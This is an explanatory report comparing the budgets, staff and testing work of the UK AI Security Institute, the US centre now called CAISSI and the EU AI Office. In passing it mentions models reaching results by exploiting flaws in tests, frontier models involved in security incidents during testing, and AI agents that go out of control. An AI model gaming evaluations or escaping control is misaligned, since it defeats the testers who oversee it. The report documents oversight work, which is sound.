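# Government AI testing bodies and frontier developers: budgets, staff and what they allow

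## Which bodies test frontier models, and what do their budget and staff figures count?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train most of them. Since 2023, several governments have set up state testing bodies, which examine these models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or helping a user make a chemical weapon. The companies, called frontier developers, employ their own evaluation teams to do much the same work. Any comparison of the two has to start from published budgets and headcounts, which cover very different things from one organisation to the next.

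### The UK institute, the US centre and the EU AI Office

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. Its task is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests leading models before and after release, briefs policymakers, and funds and carries out research into remedies. Its research areas include cyber misuse, alignment (whether a system behaves as its makers intend), the control of systems that don't behave as intended, and the influence of AI on people's views. Developers give AISI unreleased models voluntarily, through working relationships, and no British statute obliges them to do so.

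The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which President Biden created through his 2023 executive order on AI, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the institute continued. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said the centre would be industry's main contact in government, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.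 It would also assess foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors. The tone had changed, but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's main role as "more or less the same". Its mandate is narrower than that of its British counterpart, whose budget therefore has to cover more subjects.

The next change of name is harder to date. NIST still used the name CAISI on 23 July 2026, in its *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of an open-weight model with the UK institute. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to use the new term on websites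 and in official papers but does not mention the centre. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page dating from that year, has a modification date of 30 September 2026, the day after the order. By 12 October CNA was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The centre changed its name between late July and 12 October 2026, most probably in the two weeks after the order. We can infer fairly safely that the order caused the change. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The Pentagon cited Trump's direction when it renamed its own AI office in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Agencies don't have to rewrite historical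 documents, so anyone tracing the centre's money has to search under all three names.

American testing is also voluntary. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly states that the section does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if big developers decline to take part or if the review period proves too short. It also notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so not everything the government does with developers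 is voluntary.

In the June order, Trump gave the classified benchmarking of cyber abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, with the Commerce Department consulting through NIST. The centre's budget therefore leaves out part of what the US government spends on testing models, and outsiders can't easily tell how large that part is.

The centre's leadership is less settled than its mandate. CNA, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials about six months earlier to co-manage it. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The Spanish version, N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA*, adds that the head of NIST was acting director. NIST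 has published guidance on incident readiness under the centre's new name, but such guidance does not show how a particular model performed.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which created it by a decision of January 2024, and its name has not changed since. It is the only one of the three bodies with legal powers over developers. It enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. According to the Commission's *European AI Office* page, the Commission can evaluate a model, demand information or corrective measures from its provider, and impose sanctions. Having the power to evaluate models does not mean that the office runs a test programme. Only one of its six units, "AI Safety", comes close to a testing body. The others cover areas such as robotics, compliance, innovation policy and health, so a figure for the whole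 office is a poor measure of its testing.

### What a model evaluation is

The simplest model evaluations put a fixed set of questions to a model and report the share it answers correctly. One example is DualChem, which Scale AI published in October 2026 in partnership with the US centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone who intends harm. Experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Scale keeps the data private because a model that has seen the questions in training can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

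A score is more precise when the test has more questions. If a model gets a share *p* of *N* questions right, and the questions are a fair sample of the subject, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For a score of 67%, that is about 4 percentage points either way on 600 questions and about 12 on 60, which is too wide to separate a good model from a middling one. The joint test of Kimi K3 reported success rates with error bars for this reason, though its tasks were harder to build than exam questions because the model received a known software vulnerability and had to develop a complete working attack.

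A score also depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools such as a code interpreter, repeated attempts or further training. Suppose a model completes an attack in one try out of ten. A tester who allows a single attempt will report a 10% success rate. One who allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if the attempts are independent. Both rates are correct, but the second is closer to what a patient attacker would experience. It is dangerous to treat a low score after weak elicitation as proof that the model lacks the ability.

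Testing depth is the broader term for how thoroughly testers examine a model. It covers the number of risk areas tested, the effort put into elicitation, the number of attempts, the quality of the comparison with humans, and whether anyone reads the transcripts. In DualChem, Scale's researchers also found that models answered most of the questions that the models themselves had identified as possibly harmful, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown. Madhu Sehwag, the research lead, said this surprised her more than anything else in the results.

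Her team was interested in "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. An exam measures uplift only indirectly. Measuring it directly would mean giving one group of novices a task with the model and another group the same task without it, then comparing how far each got, which takes recruits, supervision and weeks of work. Reviewing transcripts also takes time, but without them testers can credit a model with a skill when it reached the right result by exploiting a flaw in the test. This problem is serious enough that the US centre has published a research post on cheating in evaluations. Each of these additions uses staff hours or computing, so deeper testing needs a larger budget.

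### What a money figure can mean

Public money passes through several stages before a testing body spends it, and published figures come from all of them. In Britain, the Treasury agrees a settlement with each department, which is a spending limit covering several years. The department then divides the money in an annual plan, which it can revise. A minister who announces the settlement will quote the total, which readers can easily mistake for a yearly sum.

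In the United States, the president sends Congress a budget request, which is only a proposal. Congress may pass an authorisation, a law that establishes or continues a programme and often sets a maximum sum, but only an appropriation makes money available. A bill authorising a large sum for the US centre could therefore pass without giving the centre any money. An agency can also receive a one-off loan from another government fund, which raises its resources for one year and may have to be repaid. Actual spending figures appear last. They are the best guide to how much work a body could pay for, and they are often lower than planned because hiring runs late.

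An agency may be given new duties without new money, so a longer list of tasks is poor evidence of a larger budget. Trump's June 2026 order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 funds for the cybersecurity clearinghouse it was told to form.

Two years with the same label may also cover different months. The UK financial year runs from April to March, while the US federal year runs from October to September and is named after the year it ends in. The UK's 2026–27 therefore overlaps with US fiscal 2026 for six months and with fiscal 2027 for the other six. A six-month shift can noticeably change a comparison if a body is growing quickly, though it hardly matters if the body's size is stable.

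The UK institute's budget includes grants to outside researchers, so not all of it pays for the institute's own testers. The institute also has priority access to national computing facilities, which may not appear in its budget, although a developer would have to buy the equivalent.

### What a staff figure can mean

Headcounts raise the same problem because the bodies count different groups of staff. The UK institute reports more than 100 technical staff, meaning researchers and engineers, and mentions its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The Commission's figure of more than 125 for the AI Office covers all staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants.

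Counting staff in full-time equivalents (FTE) accounts for part-time work. One FTE is one person's full working year, so two people working half-time count as one. Secondees, whom another organisation lends for a period, may appear in the lender's count, the borrower's or both. For example, CNA reported in October that the White House plans to bring over three senior officials from the US centre. If they stay on the Commerce Department's payroll, the centre's headcount will stay the same even though fewer people are doing its work. Headcounts can also understate the work done, because they leave out the staff of outside partners. Scale's employees helped to build DualChem, but the centre's staff figures do not include their hours. Planned posts add no testing capacity until they are filled, and the gap between planned and filled posts can be large for a body that competes with AI companies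 for engineers.

An invented example shows how much these choices can change a ratio. A state body has a funding settlement of 120 million, in any currency, over four years. It planned to spend 30 million in the first year and spent 24 million. It has filled 80 of its 100 planned posts. Of those 80 people, 40 are technical staff, and 16 of the 40 work half-time, which leaves 32 technical FTE. In the same year, a developer spent 60 million on an evaluation team of 80 technical FTE.

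| Figures in the comparison | State body | Developer | Ratio, state body to developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year settlement against one year's spending | 120 million | 60 million | 2.0 |
| One year's spending on both sides | 24 million | 60 million | 0.4 |
| Planned posts against technical FTE | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| Technical FTE on both sides | 32 | 80 | 0.4 |

The state body appears to have twice as much money as the developer on the first line, but less than half as much on the second. The budget ratio changes fivefold and the staff ratio about threefold, although the underlying facts are the same. Spending per person can also be misleading. The four-year settlement divided by 32 testers gives 3.75 million each, but both organisations spent 0.75 million per tester in that year.

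## How much money and how many people does the UK institute have?

The UK institute had a planned budget of £66 million for the financial year 2025/26, and by mid-2026 it had a little over 100 technical staff. The government had planned to give it £60 million a year from April 2026, but in October 2026 it announced another £120 million. Press reports also quote totals of £240 million and £360 million, which both cover several years and probably overlap.

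### From the 2023 taskforce to the 2025 settlement

The institute goes back to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That year the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models, and the taskforce became the institute in November. The £100 million was start-up money, not an annual budget, so we can infer little from it about what the institute cost to run in its first two years.

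In June 2025, Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced the Spending Review, a multi-year settlement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the institute's parent department, received £2 billion to carry out the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Of that, £240 million was for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025).

In October 2025 the department published a yearly breakdown that allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). Those last four years add up to £240 million, which is the June total, so adding the June and October figures together would count the same money twice.

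The plan therefore cut cash funding by £6 million, or about 9%, and then froze it. DSIT said the funding reflected "planned activity to maintain current operations", but it gave no reason for the drop. The 2025/26 figure may have included one-off costs. If inflation ran at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £56.5 million bought in 2026/27. Salaries usually rise too, so the institute would have had to find savings to keep the same people.

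The institute's budget was frozen even though DSIT's research and development budget was due to grow in real terms, to a total of £58.5 billion over the four years. The institute's £240 million is about 0.4% of that total. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, was to rise from £8.8 billion in 2025/26 to just under £10 billion in 2029/30. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk projects, was to more than double, from £184 million to £400 million. Of the nine lines in the table, only the institute's has the same sum in all four years.

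### Why £240 million is not the institute's annual budget

In 2025 the government agreed to give the institute £240 million over four years, starting in April 2026. The institute's budget for the year before that was about £66 million. Commentators often misread the £240 million. Mint's *AI oversight*, for example, says the institute "got" it in 2025 and also has an annual budget of about £66 million. If the institute spent the £240 million evenly, it would have used about £35 million by the end of October 2026, seven months into the four years.

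The £360 million that The New York Times reported in May 2026 is harder to explain. The newspaper described it as the government money behind the institute and gave no breakdown. The £240 million settlement and the new £120 million add up to £360 million, but the government announced the £120 million five months after the article. The £100 million of 2023, the £66 million for 2025/26 and the £240 million settlement add up to £406 million, which is more than the newspaper's figure. If the newspaper meant all the money from 2023 to 2030, only £54 million would be left for the period before April 2025, about half of what the government had announced for the taskforce. The institute may never have received or spent the other half. Without a breakdown, the £360 million is a poor basis for any calculation, and it is certainly not a yearly figure.

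### Planned money and spent money

The £66 million is a planned figure, published when the year was half over. DSIT warned that its figures were a guide and might not match actual spending. It could also move money between years, reallocate funds from programmes that underspent, and cut back investments that were not delivering. A body could therefore lose part of its budget if it hired more slowly than expected, or receive more if it had found good uses for the money.

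Departmental accounts are the usual place to check what was spent. In its annual report and accounts for 2025–26, published in July 2026, DSIT (2026) credited the institute with testing more than 30 advanced models and securing access agreements with the major developers. The permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, made these claims in a statement that does not give the cost of the work. The £66 million should therefore be labelled "planned" in any comparison with a developer's actual spending.

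In July 2026 the prime minister moved the institute and responsibility for AI strategy from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. The move will make the institute's spending harder to track. Because it happened partway through the 2026/27 financial year, anyone looking for the institute's actual spending that year will probably have to check both departments' accounts.

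The AI Security Institute's website still advertised "£66m in funding per financial year" in June 2026, after the year with the £60 million plan had begun. The page may have been out of date, or the department may have topped up the budget. The difference hardly affects comparisons with other bodies.

### The extra £120 million

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money is for testing new AI systems, doing research and developing technical standards. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the announcement followed months of growing concern about AI safety, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. The trade association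 techUK had asked for the increase in its Budget submission and called it "a welcome win" in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million covers, though it gave periods for other items in the same release, such as £23 million "over the next three years" for the AI Economics Institute, which studies the effects of AI on jobs and growth. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), which covered the Budget itself, and techUK both repeat the £120 million without a period. Any annual figure therefore depends on how many years are assumed. The calculations in the table below are not a government plan. They spread the £120 million evenly and add it to the £60 million a year that DSIT had already planned.

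| Assumed period | Extra per year | Yearly total | Change from the £66 million of 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | £60 million | £120 million | +82% |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million | +52% |
| Four years | £30 million | £90 million | +36% |

Perhaps the most natural guess is that the £120 million will be spent over three years, because three full financial years of the settlement remained after the Budget, from 2027/28 to 2029/30. But the government could also spend some of it before April 2027, or put most of it into a single large purchase such as computing equipment. In all three cases the increase is much larger than the earlier £6 million cut, which the £120 million would only just offset if it were spread over 20 years.

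This may not all go to testing. Writing technical standards, for example, is useful but takes specialists who could otherwise be examining models.

The institute's £120 million is about 29% of the security part of the Budget package, which techUK put at more than £415 million. The rest includes £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which is to use AI in cyber defence, and £70 million for a centre to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Professional Security also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) go out of control. The unit's work will be close to the institute's research on controlling AI systems, but the Budget funds it separately.

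### The credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab

As part of the same package, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits (free use of their models) and related support to a new body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, not to the institute. The lab will be an independent non-profit, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, and its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will use frontier models for this work, whereas the institute examines them.

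The government is putting £100 million into the lab. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million, including credits and technical support. The lab can't spend either company's contribution on salaries or equipment. The companies set the prices of their own models, so the credits may cost them much less than their face value.

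### What the budget pays for besides testing

DSIT's table has a single line for the institute. It does not separate salaries from computing, grants or contracts with outside firms, and it does not separate testing from other research. We can still identify several other expenses that leave less money for testing.

Grants are the easiest spending to see. The institute reports that it is mobilising more than £15 million for outside researchers. Its largest scheme is the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this, and Microsoft and others also contributed, so the public share is below about £21.4 million and not all of the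 £27 million comes out of the institute's budget.

Through the fund, a developer whose models the institute tests also helps pay for work that the institute leads. The sum is small next to the institute's budget and goes to outside researchers, not the testers, but it is still relevant to judging the institute's independence.

A second scheme, the Challenge Fund, has £5 million for research into AI misuse and the protection of critical systems. It awards up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, so it can fund at least 25 projects. The grants can improve testing indirectly, for instance if a university team develops a better method, but they don't increase the number of people available to test a new model when a developer hands it over a few weeks before release.

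Ministers have also added to the institute's duties. When Peter Kyle, then science secretary, renamed it in February 2025, he set up a criminal misuse team inside it to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". This greatly widens the field to include any developer in the world that releases a capable model. But he also narrowed the remit by ruling out work on bias and freedom of speech.

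If the institute has 100 technical staff, they cost roughly £29 million a year at most, or 44% of the 2025/26 budget. This assumes that each earns £145,000, the maximum for staff other than senior leaders according to The New York Times, and that pensions, employer taxes and overheads double the cost. The true figure is probably lower, because not everyone earns the maximum. The rest of the budget has to cover senior leaders, policy and operations staff, computing, grants and contracts.

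This calculation does not give the share that goes to testing, because some technical staff do alignment research or study how AI influences people's opinions, while some of the computing and outside contracts will support tests. Estimating that share would require the institute's internal accounts.

### Computing outside the budget

The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of national computing, according to its website. This computing belongs to two public programmes, the AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme. Exascale machines can do at least a billion billion calculations per second. The Spending Review funded a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource separately from the institute's £240 million, according to Civil Service World's list of the settlement.

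The £1.5 billion is the value of the whole programme, so adding it all to the institute's resources would overstate them. The institute shares the machines with many other users. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes the AI Research Resource as free computing for researchers, businesses and start-ups. Priority access means the institute can get time on the machines ahead of other users, which is valuable when a test has a deadline.

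Public computing also helps more with some tests than with others. The institute can run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on any suitable machine. Developers usually run closed models on their own systems, so testers send questions to those systems and the developer supplies the computing. The access the developer grants and the number of people available to design tests are then more likely than computing to limit the testing. Public machines remain useful for the institute's own experiments.

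### Staff, pay and recruitment

The institute's website listed "100+ technical staff" in June 2026, and DSIT's annual report gave a similar figure in July. But the New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May. Both figures can be right only if the institute has almost no non-technical staff, which is unlikely for a body that briefs ministers and manages grants. The newspaper most likely mistook the number of technical staff for the total. More than 100 technical staff is the safer figure to use, and the total headcount must be higher.

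All three figures date from within a few months of each other, so they show the institute's size in 2026 but not how quickly it grew. They are not full-time equivalents. In June 2026 the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, so at least one senior person was dividing her time. The institute also draws on people it does not employ. Kyle's letter mentions close work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, whose experts are counted in those bodies' own staff figures.

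Dividing the £66 million budget by 100 technical staff gives £660,000 per person. That is more than four times the maximum salary below senior level, which shows how much of the money goes on things other than technical staff's salaries. If the true number of staff were 120, for example, the figure would be £550,000.

The pay ceiling of £145,000 was worth about $195,000 in May 2026, which is high for the British civil service but low for the AI field. The New York Times described recruitment as a challenge. It reported that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, and that some called their time in government a "tour of duty". The extra £120 million will let the institute offer more jobs, but it will not raise pay for each job unless the government also raises the ceiling.

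Even so, the institute has hired senior people from the companies whose models it tests. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, where he was chief AI officer. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models to find weaknesses in their safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

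Former developer staff know how companies build and test their models, which a government could not easily learn in another way. They may also have friends at their old employers or own shares in them. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times was reporting that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Few candidates would have to give up gains that large, but engineers who hold shares in a fast-growing developer face a similar choice.

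The phrase "tour of duty" suggests that some staff plan to leave after a few years, and replacing them would use up part of the next year's hiring. If 20 of 100 technical staff left in a year (an invented figure), the institute would need 20 recruits to stay the same size and 60 to reach 140. Experienced testers are also hard to replace, since they know how earlier models behaved and which tests gave misleading results. Neither the institute's website nor the permanent secretary's statement gives a leaving rate, so we cannot tell how much of the new money will be spent on replacing people who leave.

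## How much does the US centre have, and how much is it said to need?

Congress has provided about $10 million a year for the US centre since fiscal 2024, and a loan brought its resources to roughly $15 million in fiscal 2026. The administration asked for $27 million for 2027. Estimates of what the centre needs run from $26 million for a basic operation to about $100 million. By 12 November 2026 Congress had not appropriated any of the larger sums.

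### What Congress appropriated from 2024 to 2026

The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Appropriators set out the terms for 2026 in an explanatory statement, the document in which they tell agencies how to divide the money in a spending law. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, NIST must put "no less than" $55 million into AI research and measurement, and can use "up to" $10 million to expand that work through the centre.

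The $55 million is therefore a minimum for NIST as a whole, of which the centre could receive at most $10 million. Treating the full amount as the centre's budget would overstate it more than fivefold. The rest pays for AI work elsewhere in the agency. For example, NIST (2026) told its advisers in March that its Information Technology Laboratory studies deepfakes and helps organisations assess their own AI systems.

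President Trump signed the law on 23 January 2026, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* by the budget tracker fedbudgetguy. By then the centre had worked for nearly four months of the fiscal year without knowing its allocation. MeriTalk reported in *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* that the deal also directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities. The centre's own allocation stayed the same, however.

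Actual spending figures are available only for NIST's AI programme as a whole, not for the centre within it. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a 2025 appropriation of $51.0 million for the programme, of which NIST committed $38.2 million, or about 75%. For 2026 it planned to commit $70.0 million against a new appropriation of $56.0 million, with most of the difference coming from money left over from 2025. The centre may also have underspent.

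### Why some sources say $10 million and others $15 million

The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies pay for new technology. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, splits the loan evenly between fiscal 2025 and 2026. Adding $5 million to the $10 million appropriation brings its estimate of the centre's 2026 funding to about $15 million. The $10 million figure in other sources covers only the appropriation.

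The government made the loan before the centre changed its name in 2025 and for a narrower purpose, mainly testing models and developing good practice for federal agencies that use AI. The Institute for Progress includes it because this work overlaps with the centre's current tasks. That seems reasonable for measuring how much testing the centre could pay for in 2026, but it would be wrong to treat $15 million as permanent funding.

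The even split is also an approximation. NIST's 2025 accounts include a transfer of $4.3 million for "IT modernization" from the General Services Administration, the agency that houses the fund, but don't link it to the centre. If this was the first part of the loan, $5.7 million remained for 2026, and the centre had $15.7 million that year. Under either split, a 2027 appropriation of $10 million would leave the centre with about a third less than in 2026.

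### The request for 2027

For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress for $27 million for the centre, an existing base of $11 million plus an expansion of $16 million. NIST does not explain why the base is $1 million above the 2026 ceiling. It planned to spend $11 million of the expansion on rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million on research and published evaluations.

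*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by NIST's budget and planning directors, gives a slightly higher figure of $28 million, up $17 million from $11 million. The difference is probably an inflation adjustment. NIST's whole AI programme would also grow by $17 million, from $56 million to $73 million, with $16.05 million for the expansion and $0.95 million for inflation. The slides seem to attribute all of that increase to the centre. The $27 million figure is safer because the formal submission states it directly.

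The table shows how NIST would use the $16.05 million, grouping its spending categories.

| Use of the 2027 increase | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $3.7 million | 23% |
| Staff benefits | $1.4 million | 9% |
| Research contracts and other bought-in services | $5.7 million | 35% |
| Equipment and its maintenance | $2.2 million | 14% |
| Communications and utilities | $1.9 million | 12% |
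| Grants | $0.8 million | 5% |
| Supplies, travel and other costs | $0.4 million | 2% |

Less than a third of the increase would go directly to staff. It would create 34 posts, including five AI evaluation scientists, five AI research scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber work. But NIST expected these posts to provide only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year because recruitment takes time. Most of the scientists and engineers would earn either $143,913 or $169,279, depending on grade, which is below the UK institute's ceiling of about $195,000.

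In return, NIST promised to publish eight test reports on frontier models in 2027, compared with four if it did not get the increase. By 2029, the figures would be twelve with the increase and five without it. The four extra reports in 2027 would cost less than $4 million each, because the $16 million also pays for research and new test methods. The target is already in some doubt, since the centre had stopped publishing its research by November.

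The centre was an exception to the cuts in NIST's proposed budget. The administration wanted to reduce the agency's total funding from $1.847 billion to $854 million, although about $663 million of that reduction was funding for one-off projects chosen by members of Congress. AI was the only programme with a proposed increase. Quantum science would lose $29.5 million and biotechnology $20.4 million.

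### What has happened to the request in Congress

The House committee's version would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million in 2027, according to Gates and Szakal. That is slightly less than the administration's request of $729.2 million and 14% below the 2026 level. The slides give no separate amount for the centre. If House appropriators funded the full expansion, NIST would have to pay for it from a smaller laboratory budget.

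The Senate was further behind. Its Appropriations Committee's draft bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related* (2026), is dated 12 November 2026 and carries a notice that the committee was still preparing to debate and amend it. In the summary of its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee supports AI research at NIST and two other science agencies. That support does not set an amount for the centre, and the exact wording matters, because the words "up to" in the 2026 statement made the centre's figure a maximum.

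By then, six weeks into fiscal 2027, Congress had not enacted a full-year appropriation for the Commerce Department. Congress normally covers such gaps with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds most agencies at close to the previous year's level and usually stops them from starting new programmes. Under such a law, the centre would have about $10 million a year and could not count on the 34 posts.

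The table keeps the different kinds of money apart.

| Fiscal year | Kind of figure | Sum for the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Received | $10 million |
| 2025 | Received | $10 million, plus part of the loan |
| 2026 | Appropriated, as a maximum | $10 million, plus the rest of the loan |
| 2027 | Requested by the administration | $27 million |
| 2027 | Full-year appropriation by 12 November 2026 | None |

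### How many people work at the centre

NIST's AI programme, which includes the centre, had 67 full-time equivalent staff in 2025 and planned to have 82 in 2026, across 93 posts. NIST's budget papers do not count the centre's staff separately, but the programme's figures are a rough upper limit, because most of its money goes elsewhere.

We can estimate the centre's staff more closely from its budget. Its $11 million base is 19% of the AI programme's budget, and 19% of 93 posts is about 18. NIST's planned increase comes to about $472,000 for each new post, including contracts and equipment. At that rate, $11 million would support 23 posts, and the $15 million that includes the loan would support 32. The centre probably had between 20 and 30 people on its payroll in 2026, but this estimate could be well off if its staff cost more or less than NIST's average.

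People paid by other agencies also do some of the centre's work. The centre leads a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members include the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Experts from the member agencies help with evaluations but stay on their own agencies' payrolls, as do some detailees (the American term for secondees).

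Departures have a large effect on a group this small. If the centre has 25 employees, the three senior officials whom the White House wanted to move are 12% of them. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), other people had already left, the government had dismissed one director in April within days of hiring him, and his successor had resigned after a few months. Candidates may well hesitate to join when they can't tell who will be in charge.

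Hiring was hard even before these changes. In March NIST asked its advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to attract them for "tours of duty", a phrase the UK institute also uses, and agreed that this would take more resources.

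### The Institute for Progress cost model

The most detailed public estimate of the centre's needs comes from the Institute for Progress, which published a cost model in 2026, after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It estimated the staff and other costs for each task that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and Commerce Secretary Lutnick had given the centre. It also talked to evaluation organisations and compared its estimates with staffing at similar bodies, including the UK institute.

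The result was two versions of the centre. A limited centre would cost $26 million a year and run core tests on new American and foreign models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, cyber abilities, hidden backdoors and Chinese state propaganda. It would have a small team for international standards and little contact with industry or the intelligence agencies. An equipped centre would cost $84 million. It would test more often and more widely, help direct intelligence gathering on foreign AI projects, and work with infrastructure companies on reports of AI-enabled attacks.

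The main unit in the model is one employee, at an all-in cost of about $350,000. This starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and internal running costs. The multiplier comes from NIST's own accounts, where the ratio was 1.78. The model then adds 10% for other overheads. It takes the total so far and adds a further 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. For *N* employees, the annual budget is therefore:

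*N* × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ *N* × $454,000

Dividing each budget by $454,000 gives the size of the centre that it would pay for.

| | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $26 million | $84 million |
| Implied staff | about 57 | about 185 |
| Staff at $350,000 each | $20.0 million | $64.7 million |
| Other overheads | $2.0 million | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | $2.2 million | $7.1 million |
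| Computing | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |

These headcounts are calculated from the published percentages. They include all staff, not only technical staff, because the model applies the same cost of $350,000 to every role. The Institute for Progress acknowledges that this figure is too high for administrators and too low for senior technical staff.

The costs of the model's four areas of work offer a partial check on its totals of 185 staff and up to $84 million. The equipped centre would spend $24.6 million on developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million on running evaluations and monitoring the field, $10.2 million on sharing findings and working with industry, and $3.5 million on bringing in expertise. These add up to $52.0 million, or about 149 people, which would leave 36 leaders and support staff, one for every four others. But the think tank describes a ratio of one for every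 six to ten, which would give 15 to 25 support staff and a total budget of $74 million to $79 million. Leaders outside the ratio may explain the gap, and the $84 million is in any case an "up to" figure. The think tank's public spreadsheet has the full breakdown, but on these figures alone it is safer to treat 185 as accurate to within about 20 people.

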